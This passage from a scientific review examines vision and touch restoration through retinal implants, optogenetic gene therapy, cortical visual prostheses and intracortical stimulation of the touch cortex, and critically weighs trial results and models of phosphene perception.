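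Pixel size limits detail. A person with normal sight can distinguish 30 pairs of light and dark stripes in one degree of the visual field, which covers 288 micrometres of the retina. Each pair needs at least two pixels, one per stripe, so normal vision corresponds to pixels of 288 ÷ 30 ÷ 2 = 4.8 micrometres. PRIMA's pixels are about 21 times larger, which limits acuity to about 20/417.

### The PRIMA trial

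*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) reports the main trial. Surgeons at 17 sites in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people, who were 79 years old on average and had an acuity of 20/320 or worse in the treated eye. After 12 months, the researchers could assess 32 of them. Three of the others had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Thirty of the 32 perceived light in the central region where they had been blind.

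On a standard eye chart, 26 of the 32 participants read at least ten more letters than before the operation. The average gain was 25.5 letters when participants could choose whether to use the glasses, and 24.5 when they all wore them. The 25.5-letter gain corresponds to reading print about a third as large as before. The largest gain was 59 letters. Without the glasses, average acuity had not changed.

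Magnification accounts for much of this. During the chart test, participants could zoom in by up to 12 times and adjust the brightness. Without zoom, their average acuity through the chip was 20/417, exactly the limit set by the pixels and about as good as their existing peripheral vision. The trial therefore shows that people can read with a blind part of the retina, but the letters they gained came from the chip and the zoom together. Other magnifying aids typically add about 12 letters, but they enlarge the whole view, whereas PRIMA enlarges only the central image and leaves natural side vision unchanged. No control group used the same magnification without an implant, and participants and researchers knew who had the device.

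Users needed time to learn. Six months after surgery, 20 of 35 users had gained at least ten letters, and the average gain with the glasses was 16. Training and practice may account for part of the later improvement. By the end of the year, 27 of the 32 were reading letters, numbers or words at home, and 22 reported medium to high satisfaction. A questionnaire about how poor vision affects daily life showed no change, though Holz and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questionnaire may not suit people who see so little.

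Nineteen participants had 26 serious adverse events after the operation, such as raised pressure in the eye, bleeding and tears in the retina, most of them within two months. The damaged area grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and 2.5 in the untreated ones, a difference the researchers attribute to the surgery. Science Corporation, which makes PRIMA, designed the trial and analysed the data, which an independent board reviewed.

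PRIMA received European approval in July 2026 and can be sold in 30 countries, according to New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries*. It is not yet approved in the United States. In October 2026, Science Corp. (2026) announced its own results after 36 months. People gained 29 letters on average, and 14 of 18 gained at least 15. But 38 people received the chip, and the 20 missing from these results may include people who did badly. If none of those 20 had kept a gain of at least 15 letters, the share would be 37% instead of 78%.

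### Giving surviving cells a light-sensitive protein

Optogenetics makes surviving retinal cells sensitive to light without electrodes. A doctor injects the eye with a harmless virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and the cells begin to make that protein. One widely used example, channelrhodopsin-2, comes from a green alga. It forms a channel in the cell's membrane that opens in response to light and lets in positively charged particles, which raises the cell's voltage. A ganglion cell that normally depends on signals from rods and cones can then respond to light directly.

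*Partial recovery of visual function in a blind patient after optogenetic therapy* (Sahel, Boulanger-Scemama and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such case, in a 58-year-old man with retinitis pigmentosa who had been blind for 15 years. The researchers gave the ganglion cells of his worse eye the light-sensitive protein ChrimsonR. About four and a half months later, he began training with goggles that detect changes in light and project matching pulses onto the retina. With the goggles he could perceive, locate, count and touch objects on a table, which he could not do before treatment. He could also identify pedestrian crossings in the street, Sahel told McGrath in *Gene Therapy Breakthrough*.

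The researchers also recorded his brain activity in trials with and without a tumbler present. In 78% of trials, a computer program correctly identified from the recordings alone whether the tumbler was there, according to Sorbonne Université's *Optogenetic Methods Restore Partial Vision in a Blind Patient*. This is evidence that the tumbler affected the visual parts of his brain, but it does not show how the tumbler looked to him. Because of the pandemic, he was the only patient the team had been able to train and test by then.

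Later results from the same treatment, GS030, cover nine patients over 12 months. *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors in Retinal Gene Therapy* reports that some went from no perception of light to locating and counting objects, with no serious adverse events. It also notes that activating many types of ganglion cell at once may give ambiguous or distorted signals. The ON and OFF problem of Argus II recurs here, because a protein that makes every ganglion cell respond to light in the same way removes the difference between ON and OFF cells.

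Researchers can avoid some of this by targeting bipolar cells. *Technological advances in axonal regeneration and structural plasticity* notes that this may preserve more of the retina's own computation, but requires a virus that reaches the right cells efficiently. Treating people before they are completely blind might also help, because the inner retina rewires itself as the receptors die. Early treatment carries a risk, though. *Crosstalk-free optical indicator-actuator combinations for bidirectional optogenetics* describes a mouse experiment in which a light-sensitive protein in bipolar cells weakened the responses of the remaining natural receptors.

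MCO-010, from the American company Nanoscope Therapeutics, targets bipolar cells and responds to ordinary light, so patients need no goggles. Its main trial, RESTORE, randomly assigned 27 people with advanced retinitis pigmentosa to a high dose, a low dose or a sham injection, nine to each, and neither patients nor assessors knew who had received which. Nanoscope Therapeutics (2024) reported that after a year acuity had improved by the equivalent of about 17 letters at the high dose and 19 at the low dose, compared with 2.5 after the sham injection. HCPLive reported that about 30% of treated patients still had a clinically meaningful improvement after 100 weeks.

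These results need caution because the groups were small and the figures come from the company. The reported main outcome also changed. An earlier CGTLive report named a mobility test, on which treated patients did one point better than the sham group (confidence interval 0 to 3), while the company's 2024 announcement named acuity. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced in SCGE's *Efficacy and Safety of MCO-010 Optogenetic Therapy in Adults With Retinitis Pigmentosa*, lists no posted results.

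In September 2026 the FDA accepted Nanoscope's application to sell MCO-010 (Filkins, 2026, *FDA accepts BLA for MCO-010 in retinitis pigmentosa*). Acceptance means the agency will review the evidence, and the company expects a decision in the first half of 2027, according to Retinal Physician.

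## What happens when the visual cortex is stimulated directly?

Cortical implants are meant for people whose optic nerves no longer work. They send current directly into the visual cortex. Some neuroscientists think the primary area of this cortex is part of the tissue that makes up a visual experience.

### From the surface into the cortex

In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed electrodes on the back of a blind woman's right hemisphere. When they passed current through the electrodes, she saw light (phosphenes) in the left half of her visual field, according to *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*. In all, Brindley built three wireless arrays of platinum electrodes, and each produced many phosphenes.

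William Dobelle's group found that phosphenes appeared as soon as stimulation began and vanished when it stopped. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an early prototype that used six electrodes to present braille letters as phosphenes. Its user read them with 73–85% accuracy. A later system with 64 electrodes and a television camera let a blind person walk between the objects in a room. Dobelle's design used a connector that passed through the skin. *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* links its limitations to later reports of system failures, infections and seizures.

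Surface electrodes can need several milliamps to produce a phosphene because they sit some distance from the neurons they stimulate. In the 1990s, Edward Schmidt's group at the US National Institutes of Health put fine wires into a blind volunteer's visual cortex instead. Currents between 1.9 and 80 microamps produced phosphenes over four months, and some of the phosphenes were coloured. The volunteer became less sensitive with repeated stimulation.

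### The map and the camera

The primary visual cortex of each hemisphere represents the opposite half of the visual field, which is why Brindley and Lewin's patient saw light on her left. Its map of the visual field, which neuroscientists call retinotopic, gives far more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, describe it with the formula

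*w = k · log(z + a)*

where *z* is a complex number that represents a place in the visual field and *w* is the matching place on the flattened cortex. They set *k*, the overall scale, to 15 and *a*, which determines how much cortex serves the centre, to 0.5 degrees. With *w* in millimetres, the first degree out from the centre of gaze takes up 15 × ln(1.5 ÷ 0.5), or about 16.5 mm of cortex. The degree between 10 and 11 takes up only 1.4 mm.

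The formula roughly predicts where a phosphene will appear, but brains differ, so researchers also map each person's phosphenes. They stimulate one electrode at a time and ask the person to point to the light or draw it. A blind person has no visible mark to keep their gaze on while doing this. Zhou and colleagues describe a more stable procedure for Orion, an implant on the surface of the cortex. Participants use both hands to keep a fixed reference point, and the researchers fit their answers to the logarithmic map.

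As with Argus II, a camera on a pair of glasses supplies the picture, and users scan a scene by turning their heads. A processor simplifies the scene, selects the electrodes whose phosphenes fall in the right places, and sends each one a train of pulses. In the CORTIVIS trial in Spain, the processor imitated some of the retina's filtering. A typical train in that trial delivered about 50 pulses in a sixth of a second, a rate of 300 per second. Stronger currents generally make phosphenes brighter and larger.

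### The first CORTIVIS participant

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) reports the first CORTIVIS case. The participant was a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years because of toxic damage to her optic nerves. Surgeons placed a square array of 96 needles in her right occipital cortex, near the border between the primary visual cortex and the next visual area, V2. Each needle was 1.5 mm long and 400 micrometres from its neighbours.

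Zhou and colleagues report that 88 of the 96 electrodes produced phosphenes. A single electrode needed 66.8 microamps on average, with a standard deviation of 36.5, so some electrodes needed several times as much current as others. When the researchers stimulated several electrodes together, each needed less current. Electrodes only 400 micrometres apart could produce separate percepts.

After training, she recognized letters such as I, L, C, V and O when the researchers stimulated groups of electrodes in matching patterns. In one test, she located objects correctly in every trial by using the camera and moving her head. The currents she needed stayed stable for the six months of the study, and the researchers could still record clear signals from neurons that had received no input from the eyes for 16 years. Surgeons then removed the array without complications. The woman had not expected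 to regain her sight. Advanced Science News' *Brain implant helps a blind woman see simple shapes* reports that she told the University of Utah she would always be blind but wanted to help people in the future.

She could use the phosphenes to identify letters, but she had to learn which pattern went with which letter. In *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, a commentary on the case, Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues (2021) warned that activating electrodes in a pattern often fails to produce the expected percept, whether the electrodes lie on the cortex or inside it. Beauchamp had led earlier work on letters with surface electrodes.

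The CORTIVIS team has since implanted more people. One, who had no eyes, could locate objects accurately when the researchers combined the implant with gaze tracking. In two others, who were totally blind, the researchers used the same 100-electrode arrays to stimulate the cortex and record from it for six months. The recorded activity predicted how much current a phosphene needed, how bright it looked, and how far apart in time two pulses had to be for the person to tell them apart. These predictions link the participants' reports to measurable events in the cortex but do not establish that those events make up the experience. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another participant regained some natural sight.

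*Brain–Computer Interfaces* summarizes a 2023 study of three blind volunteers with arrays of this kind. Before surgery, the researchers used magnetic pulses through the skull to find a place where stimulation reliably caused phosphenes. The volunteers reportedly learned to recognize colour, shape and motion, but the summary gives no scores.

### Orion and the other trials

| Device | Electrodes | People reported | Longest follow-up in people |
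|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (Cortigent, US) | 60 on the surface of the cortex | 6 | 6 years |
| CORTIVIS (Miguel Hernández University, Spain) | 96 or 100 inside the cortex | 4 | 6 months |
| ICVP (Illinois Institute of Technology, US) | 400 or 512 inside the cortex | 2 | 3 years |
| Gennaris (Monash University, Australia) | Up to 473 inside the cortex | None; tested in sheep | None |

Second Sight, the maker of Argus II, originally built Orion. Before the Orion trial, researchers tested visual cortex stimulation with a device designed for epilepsy. They placed it over the right occipital cortex of a patient who had been blind for eight years and followed the patient for 19 months. Each contact kept producing a similar phosphene in about the same place.

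Combining phosphenes into shapes was harder. Stimulating two electrodes more than 4 mm apart usually produced two separate phosphenes. Stimulating three or more electrodes often produced a pattern, but its position, size and orientation varied considerably from trial to trial. In two Orion users, stimulating many electrodes at once did not produce a coherent shape. The researchers had more success when they stimulated electrodes in quick succession, like tracing a letter on a person's palm. They also divided current between neighbouring electrodes to place a phosphene between them, a technique called current steering. With only five electrodes, they could present seven letter shapes that blind participants identified accurately.

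Fernández and colleagues point out that, with this method, each electrode has to finish before the next begins, so the user sees one phosphene at a time, and a moving object may change position before the device finishes tracing it. They also worry that the large currents of surface electrodes could make the cortex prone to seizures. Researchers interviewed the families of 12 of 16 people with visual cortex implants and learned that three recipients had had generalized seizures, which they attributed to the stimulation.

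Cortigent's 2026 report on its Orion implant covers six participants over six years. More than 96% of the electrodes still worked, and the company reported improvements in identifying objects and detecting motion. Blind participants could reportedly locate targets the size of a fist and detect a moving bar. One participant had a seizure early in the trial. The company ran this small trial itself and plans a larger one before applying for approval.

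The ICVP consists of many small wireless arrays, each with 16 stimulating electrodes. Surgeons put 25 of these arrays into the first participant's right hemisphere. After nine months, the participant could distinguish striped patterns at an acuity of 2.3 logMAR (about 20/4,000) or better. An acuity of 20/4,000 is roughly three times coarser than the best recorded with Argus II. When connected to an ordinary or heat-sensing camera, the implant helped the participant judge which way someone was walking and tell occupied chairs from empty ones. The chair task is easier with a heat-sensing camera because a seated person is warmer than the furniture.

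Gennaris uses separate tiles with 43 electrodes each. Researchers implanted ten tiles in three sheep and stimulated through seven of them for three months, more than 2,700 hours in total, without adverse health effects. The developers are preparing for human trials.

### Letters in monkeys

The largest published test of shape perception through the visual cortex used two macaques. Chen's group gave them arrays with 1,024 electrodes and stimulated the primary visual cortex while recording from V4, a later visual area. The monkeys first learned to use dots on a screen to tell apart letters such as T and L, or directions of movement. The researchers then replaced the dots with phosphenes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* that the monkeys transferred what they had learned to the phosphenes. The monkeys' accuracy for direction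 of movement was 70–80%, according to He and colleagues.

The monkeys applied a rule they had learned with visible dots to the electrical patterns, which suggests that the phosphenes resembled the dots at least in their arrangement. A monkey trained only on electrical patterns might learn that one odd sensation means "left" and another means "right", without seeing any shape. The transfer does not show how the individual phosphenes looked.

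### Cells that fire out of character

Each neuron in the primary visual cortex has a receptive field, the region of the visual field where light affects its firing. Many neurons respond best to an edge at a particular angle, and some respond more strongly to one eye than the other. Neurons respond to an increase in light in some parts of their receptive fields and to a decrease in others. An edge in a real scene therefore excites some neurons in a small patch of cortex and leaves others quiet.

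An electric current lacks this selectivity and fires whichever cells and fibres it brings to threshold. Hu and colleagues describe the activated cells as a sparse, scattered population. The fibres then excite further cells through their synapses, and the pulses can cause a longer period of inhibition after the first burst.

Although the current makes neurons fire in a pattern very unlike the natural one, the person sees something simple, usually a bright spot in a consistent place. Fine and Boynton report that dark phosphenes occur only at currents barely strong enough to produce a visible phosphene, even though the current drives cells that signal darkness as well as cells that signal light. A person can therefore have a visual percept without the natural pattern of firing in the stimulated area.

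This weakens any claim that seeing a spot of light requires exactly the cells and timing that light would produce there. It is weaker evidence against the claim that experience depends on living neurons, because the electrodes affect which cells fire and when, but each spike still depends on living membranes and their ion channels. The cells that receive those spikes are also alive, and they may restore some of the normal organization of activity at later stages.

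### Why phosphenes do not add up like pixels

Argus II users rarely saw the neat dots that engineers had hoped to use as pixels, and cortical implants have a similar problem. Fine and Boynton studied this problem with a computer model they call a virtual patient, because it predicts what a person would see when a given electrode delivers a given train of pulses.

The model first calculates how strongly each pulse affects the neurons, whose response to current fades with a time constant of 0.3 milliseconds. It reduces the response when pulses follow each other too closely for the neurons to recover, then adds up activity over a longer period and limits how bright the result can become. It also calculates how the current spreads:

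*I = I₀ / (1 + K(r − rₑ)²)*

Here *I₀* is the current delivered, *r* is the distance from the centre of the electrode, *rₑ* is the electrode's radius, and *K* is 675 when distances are in millimetres. At 0.1 mm beyond the edge of a surface electrode, the current has fallen to about 13% of its original value.

The model then places a simulated neuron at each point on the cortex, with the receptive field a neuron there would have in a normal brain. It predicts the phosphene by adding these receptive fields together, giving more weight to neurons that receive more current. Like Beyeler and colleagues' model of the retina, it assumes that a neuron contributes the same patch of the visual field whether light or current has activated it.

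Fine and Boynton compared the model with human studies from the 1970s onwards:

| What the model predicted | Correlation with people's results |
|---|---|
| Current needed for pulses of different lengths | 0.80 |
| Current needed at different pulse rates | 0.77 |
| Brightness | 0.77 |
| Phosphene size at different currents | 0.83 |
| Phosphene size at different distances from the centre of gaze | 0.88 |

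The researchers chose some of the model's time constants using the same measurements of threshold and brightness that it then reproduced, and they adjusted its sensitivity between experiments, so their claim that it has no fitted parameters is too strong. Its match to how phosphene size changes with distance from the centre of gaze is a better test, because the receptive-field sizes came from recordings in monkeys. However, the model predicted larger phosphenes with an older set of monkey recordings than with the set they preferred.

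The model also reproduced a result from a sighted patient with 24 electrodes on the visual cortex. The patient could not recognize a letter when researchers stimulated its electrodes all at once, but could draw it when they stimulated them in sequence, for 50 milliseconds each with 50-millisecond gaps. Fine and Boynton judged by eye that the simulated letters were also legible only in sequence, even though the model includes no electrical or neural interaction between electrodes. They suggest that simultaneous stimulation fails mainly because people don't group the phosphenes into one figure, but they expect real interactions between electrodes to add to the problem.

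Making electrodes smaller would not solve this, because a phosphene cannot be much smaller than the receptive fields of the neurons that produce it. In the model, the longer dimension of a receptive field is 0.16 + 0.08*x* degrees, where *x* is the distance from the centre of gaze. Reducing an electrode's radius below about 0.25 mm hardly shrinks the phosphene. It may also make the phosphene harder to interpret, because neighbouring neurons tend to prefer edges at similar angles and their receptive fields add up to elongated or irregular shapes. ICVP participants have informally described phosphenes like amoebas or crosses, about half a degree across and with dark regions inside.

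Adding more electrodes has limits too. Fine and Boynton define the best spacing as the distance on the cortex that moves a phosphene by its own width. If phosphenes are as wide as the receptive fields, this is approximately

*spacing ≈ k(0.16 + 0.08x) / (x + a)*

With their values for *k* and *a*, the spacing is 4.8 mm at the centre of gaze, 1.5 mm at 5 degrees and 1.4 mm at 10 degrees. The large area of cortex devoted to central vision therefore adds much less resolution than engineers had hoped. In the simulations, an array that followed this rule gave the most recognizable picture with the fewest electrodes.

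In the CORTIVIS study, electrodes only 0.4 mm apart produced separate percepts in one woman, whereas the model predicts that their phosphenes would overlap heavily. However, her array lay near the border with V2, which the model does not include, and two phosphenes can look different without being separate enough to serve as dots in a picture. The informal ICVP reports support the model, because electrodes between 0.4 and 1.85 mm apart did not produce clearly separate points.

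People can distinguish 50 to 60 pairs of stripes per degree, which is much finer detail than a single receptive field can resolve, because the brain compares the responses of many cells with different receptive fields. Even one star in the night sky engages hundreds or thousands of neurons. To make a person see that star, a device would have to stimulate each of those neurons by roughly the right amount. Fine and Boynton conclude that the organization of the visual cortex, rather than engineering, will limit the sharpness of cortical implants for the foreseeable future. A device that could select only neurons with very small receptive fields might produce sharper vision.

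### Neuralink's Blindsight

Blindsight is a cortical implant that Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing. It would use a camera on a pair of glasses and flexible electrodes that a surgical robot inserts into the visual cortex. The company has not published detailed specifications of the clinical device.

On 3 December 2026, Musk wrote on X that the first Blindsight implant was coming soon, but he gave no date and did not identify a patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). Neuralink had not publicly reported any human implantation by November, and Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) states that nobody had yet tested the device in people. In 2025, Musk had predicted that the first operation would happen by early 2026. According to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk,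 diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*, the company considers the engineering finished and is waiting for regulators' permission.

The FDA gave Neuralink's Blindsight its "breakthrough device" designation in September 2024, which speeds up discussions and review but does not permit the company to implant or sell the device. Neuralink also has a registry for people interested in future trials, but joining it does not enrol them in one.

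The main evidence so far comes from monkeys. In June 2025, Neuralink engineer Joseph O'Doherty said that in at least two thirds of trials, stimulation made a monkey look towards where a phosphene should have appeared. Other groups had already shown that monkeys can locate phosphenes. In *Neuralink’s Blindsight Device Is Likely to Disappoint* (Uyeno, 2024), Gislin Dagnelie, who works on the ICVP, said that Neuralink had published no clear evaluation or pre-clinical work.

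Musk expects the first users to see something like Atari graphics and later versions to exceed natural sight, perhaps including infrared and ultraviolet. Seeing infrared and ultraviolet is plausible, because a camera can detect those wavelengths and the device can convert them into phosphenes. Very high resolution is less plausible if Fine and Boynton are right about receptive fields. Musk also hopes the device will work for people blind from birth, whereas He and colleagues describe cortical implants as suitable for most kinds of acquired blindness.

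## How close does electrically produced touch come to real touch?

Blind people with a cortical implant can compare phosphenes only with the sight they remember. Some people with spinal cord injuries can make a better comparison, because they have lost feeling in parts of the hand but kept it in others. Researchers can produce an artificial touch on the hand, press on skin that still has feeling, and ask how alike the two are. Dorman's group made a similar comparison between the two ears of people who are deaf on one side.

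### An interface that works in both directions

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, such as a robotic arm. A bidirectional interface also sends signals back, so the user can feel what the machine touches. According to UPMC, the medical centre linked to the University of Pittsburgh, researchers there first let a paralysed person steer a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex in 2012 and added stimulation of the touch cortex in 2015 (UPMC, 2026).

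One early participant was a 28-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord ten years before. Surgeons put two small grids of needle electrodes in his motor cortex, which controls movement, and two more in the part of the touch cortex that serves the hand. When he tried to move, the first pair recorded spikes from nearby neurons. A computer program called a decoder used these spikes to work out how he wanted a robotic hand to travel, turn and close. When the fingers met an object, sensors measured the force on them. The computer then sent current, with more current for more force, to the electrodes that produced a feeling in the matching finger. The researchers retrained the decoder each day while he watched the robotic arm move.

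The man felt the sensations in the palm and fingers of his own right hand, which he did not use during the task. Participants in such studies describe some sensations as touch or pressure and others as tingling or buzzing. In *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation*, Armenta Salas, Bashford and colleagues (2018) reported that stimulation produced feelings of body position as well as feelings on the skin.

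The Pittsburgh researchers tested whether the sensations helped him to handle objects. He moved eight objects onto a platform and poured water from one cup into another, tasks he had practised for about two years, almost always without artificial touch. Successful attempts took a median of 10.2 seconds in four sessions with stimulation and 20.9 seconds in the four sessions that followed without it, but he did not succeed more often with stimulation. Most of the difference in speed came from grasping. The median time between touching an object and lifting it was 4.6 seconds with stimulation and 13.3 seconds without. In a second task, he carried an object across a table as many times as he could in two minutes. He managed 17.8 transfers with stimulation and 15.8 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

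The improvement appeared at once and disappeared when the researchers stopped the stimulation. They concluded that he had not needed to learn what the signals meant, which fits the idea that he felt them as touch. However, he knew when the stimulation was on, and he reached for objects faster even before the robotic hand had touched anything. A buzz in the right finger at the right moment might have helped him almost as much as a natural sensation. Faster grasping is therefore good evidence that the stimulation gave him information about contact, but weak evidence about how the contact felt.

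### Edges and movement

A single electrode usually produces a feeling in one patch of the hand, called its projected field. *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (2025) reports a test with two people who had spinal cord injuries. Researchers stimulated three electrodes together whose projected fields lay in a line. The participants, who did not know the purpose of the test, said they felt an edge.

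The researchers then asked them to identify edges, shapes and movements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage expected from guessing in brackets.

| What the participant had to identify | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an edge ran along the finger, across it or in neither direction | 85 (33) | 65 (33) |
| A shape on the index finger | 82 (20) | 50 (33) |
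| A pen, a can or a ball held in several fingers | 79 (33) | Not tested |
| Which of four directions something moved in | 76 (25) | 78 (25) |

The researchers produced a feeling of movement by stimulating neighbouring electrodes one after another, for half a second each. One participant described "something moving on my fingertip". If the pulses on two electrodes overlapped, the participants felt a single event in two places. If the gap was longer than half a second, they usually felt two separate events. These limits closely match those for real taps on the skin. The participants could also tell which of two movements was faster when the speeds differed by about 56%, which is in the normal range for touch.

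A participant can pick the right answer from a short list by learning which odd feeling goes with which label. Participants' unprompted reports of edges and their drawings are harder to explain this way. The researchers had predicted the length and angle of each line from the fields of the individual electrodes, and the drawn lines matched fairly well.

These results differ from those in the visual cortex, where phosphenes produced together rarely join into a figure. On the fingertip, two points merged into one continuous sensation if their fields were closer together than the distance at which people can tell two real points apart, which is 2 to 8 mm. Complicated shapes were still hard to recognize. When the researchers stimulated all the electrodes at once, the first participant recognized letters in only 37% of trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 48% when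 they stimulated the electrodes in sequence to trace the letter, as with the cortical vision implants.

### Ten years of stimulation

In July 2026 the Pittsburgh group and its partners at the University of Chicago published a study of five people with spinal cord injuries, followed for two to ten years. According to UPMC, the sensations stayed in the hand. On average 64% of the electrodes still worked, compared with 60% in the person who had had the implant for ten years, although electrodes failed faster towards the end.

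The brain also needed more current over time. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports an average rise of 3.67 microamps a year, with large differences between electrodes. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful.

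The participants received 623 hours of stimulation in supervised sessions over a combined 27 years, or about 23 hours per person per year. Someone who wore such a device all day would reach that yearly amount within a few days, so the study does not establish that daily use is safe. The figures cover where people felt sensations and how much current it took to produce them, so they do not show whether stimulating a given electrode felt the same in the tenth year as in the first.

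### The naturalness experiment

Recordings from monkeys show that pressing a finger on an object produces a strong burst of activity across a wide area of the touch cortex when contact begins and another when it ends, with much less in between. The robotic hand described above instead raised the current in proportion to the force. Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues (2025), in *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, tested whether a pattern with bursts would feel more like real touch. They call this pattern biomimetic because it imitates the activity that touch normally produces.

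Three men with spinal cord injuries took part, including the one who had used the robotic arm. All three could still feel the pad at the base of the right thumb. A machine pressed a small tip 2 mm into this pad over 0.2 seconds, held it there for 0.6 seconds and withdrew it over 0.2 seconds. All three described the sensation as a "poke", with no buzzing or warmth.

Each trial started with this poke. Two one-second trains of electrical pulses, both at 250 pulses per second, followed in random order, and the participant said which felt more like the poke. In the linear train, the current rose, held steady and fell with the depth of the tip. In the biomimetic train, it was 80 microamps for the first and last 0.2 seconds and 40 microamps in between. Before each session, the participant adjusted the linear train until it felt as strong as the biomimetic one, so that he would not simply choose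 by strength. The researchers did not tell participants that there were only two kinds of train or that one imitated natural activity.

The researchers tested 28 electrodes, most of them 60 times. The participants chose the biomimetic train significantly more often on nine electrodes (32%) and the linear train on three, with no clear preference on the other 16. With 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two apparent preferences, so the preference for the biomimetic train is probably real. But it is small, as participants chose that train in about 59% of trials on a typical electrode. All three men preferred it on some electrodes, and only one man preferred the linear train on any.

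Hobbs and colleagues then imitated more of the natural response in two of the three men, using four neighbouring electrodes whose projected fields were close together. During the bursts at the start and end of the touch, all four delivered 80 microamps at 200 pulses per second. In between, only one stayed on, at 40 microamps and 100 pulses per second. Both the area of active cortex and the rate of firing therefore rose during the bursts. In the linear version, the current and pulse rate of all four electrodes followed the depth of the tip.

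The participants preferred the biomimetic version for 12 of the 16 groups of electrodes and did not prefer the linear version for any. For a typical group, they chose the biomimetic version in about 71% of trials. It also needed about 60% as much electric charge as the linear version to feel equally strong, which may be gentler on the tissue. The participants' preferences were the same from one day to the next, so they had not gradually learned to perceive the pattern as touch.

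The participants compared each biomimetic pattern with its own linear pattern but never compared the two biomimetic patterns with each other, so the rise from 32% to 75% does not mean that the second felt more natural than the first. The four-electrode linear pattern may have been a worse match for the poke. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of using more electrodes from the effect of changing the pulse rate.

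The participants judged which of two sensations was closer to the poke, but not how close it was. A person could choose the biomimetic train every time and still find it unlike a real touch. The participants felt most of the artificial sensations on a different part of the hand from the poke, because the researchers could not press on the same spot in every participant. The men's injuries had also reduced their natural feeling to varying degrees. The experiment included only one kind of touch, the poke.

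Some of the men explained their choices, most often by mentioning how the sensation changed over time and its lack of warmth. One said that the better match had "a clear start and stop like the poke felt" and was less warm. The men gave much the same reasons whichever train they preferred, so their descriptions do not show what made one train more natural.

Both pulse trains went through the same electrodes into the same living cortex and felt equally strong, yet people could often tell which was more like a touch. The pattern of activity therefore affects what a sensation is like, as well as whether and where the person feels it. Because changing the electrical pattern can make a sensation more natural, an unnatural sensation is not good evidence that electricity is the wrong kind of cause for experience.

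### What the settings control

Researchers can reliably control the location and intensity of an artificial touch, but its quality is hard even to assess, according to *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*. Participants in that study set their own stimulation for virtual objects.

Where a person feels the touch depends on which electrode delivers the current. Electrodes that are too close together activate many of the same neurons, and the sensations they produce are hard to tell apart. Jiang, Pancrazio and Smith (2026), in *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, combined a computer model of the cortex with results from six rats trained to distinguish patterns of stimulation. When the activated regions in the model overlapped by less than 1%, the rats chose correctly 85%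 of the time on average. When they overlapped by more than 20%, the rats performed close to chance. The analysis uses only nine comparisons, two of which compared a pattern with itself, and the model represents a monkey's cortex, so the exact figures may not apply to people.

Electrically produced touch feels stronger with more current and, in general, with a higher pulse rate. Hiremath, Tyler-Kabara and colleagues (2017), in *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex*, found both effects in a 24-year-old man with a paralysed arm, who had electrodes on the surface of the touch cortex for 28 days. Pulse rate can also change the character of a sensation. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, found that the effects of pulse rate differ from one electrode to another.

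Pulse length also affects the quality of the sensation. In the study by Hiremath and colleagues, the participant described an electrical buzz or tingling, depending on whether the pulses lasted 200 or 400 microseconds. Neither resembles an ordinary touch. Researchers know of several settings that change the quality of a sensation, but none that reliably turns tingling into pressure.

Part of the reason is that neighbouring neurons in the touch cortex respond to different features. *Biological and bionic hands* explains that some respond to the angle of an edge, others to the curve of an object, and others to its texture or the direction it slides across the skin. As in the visual cortex, an electrode activates these groups together, and Hobbs and colleagues conclude that today's devices cannot reproduce any sensation that depends on fine differences between neighbouring cells. The bursts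 in their experiment work more coarsely, by changing how much tissue is active and how fast it fires.

### Stimulating nerves in the arm

People who have lost a hand can receive artificial touch through the nerves that remain in the arm. These nerves once carried signals from the hand, so the person feels the sensation in the missing, or phantom, hand. The signal takes the normal route to the cortex, except for the lost nerve endings in the skin and the last part of the nerve. People whose spinal cord injury blocks that route need electrodes in the cortex instead.

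In 1974, researchers produced limited sensations in the phantom hand with a single electrode wrapped around a nerve. Later electrodes of this kind produced 19 different sensations, which remained stable for up to two years. Wendelken, Page and colleagues (2017), in *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, instead inserted needle electrodes into the nerves of two men who had lost their hands 21 and 16 years earlier. Each man had a grid of 100 electrodes in each of two nerves for four or five weeks.

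The men reported up to 131 sensations spread over the phantom hand, so the pathway still worked after many years without a hand. They felt the hand's position and movement as well as sensations on its skin. One man moved a virtual hand with signals recorded from one nerve, guided by a sensation from the other. The implants were not in place long enough to show whether so many distinct sensations would last.

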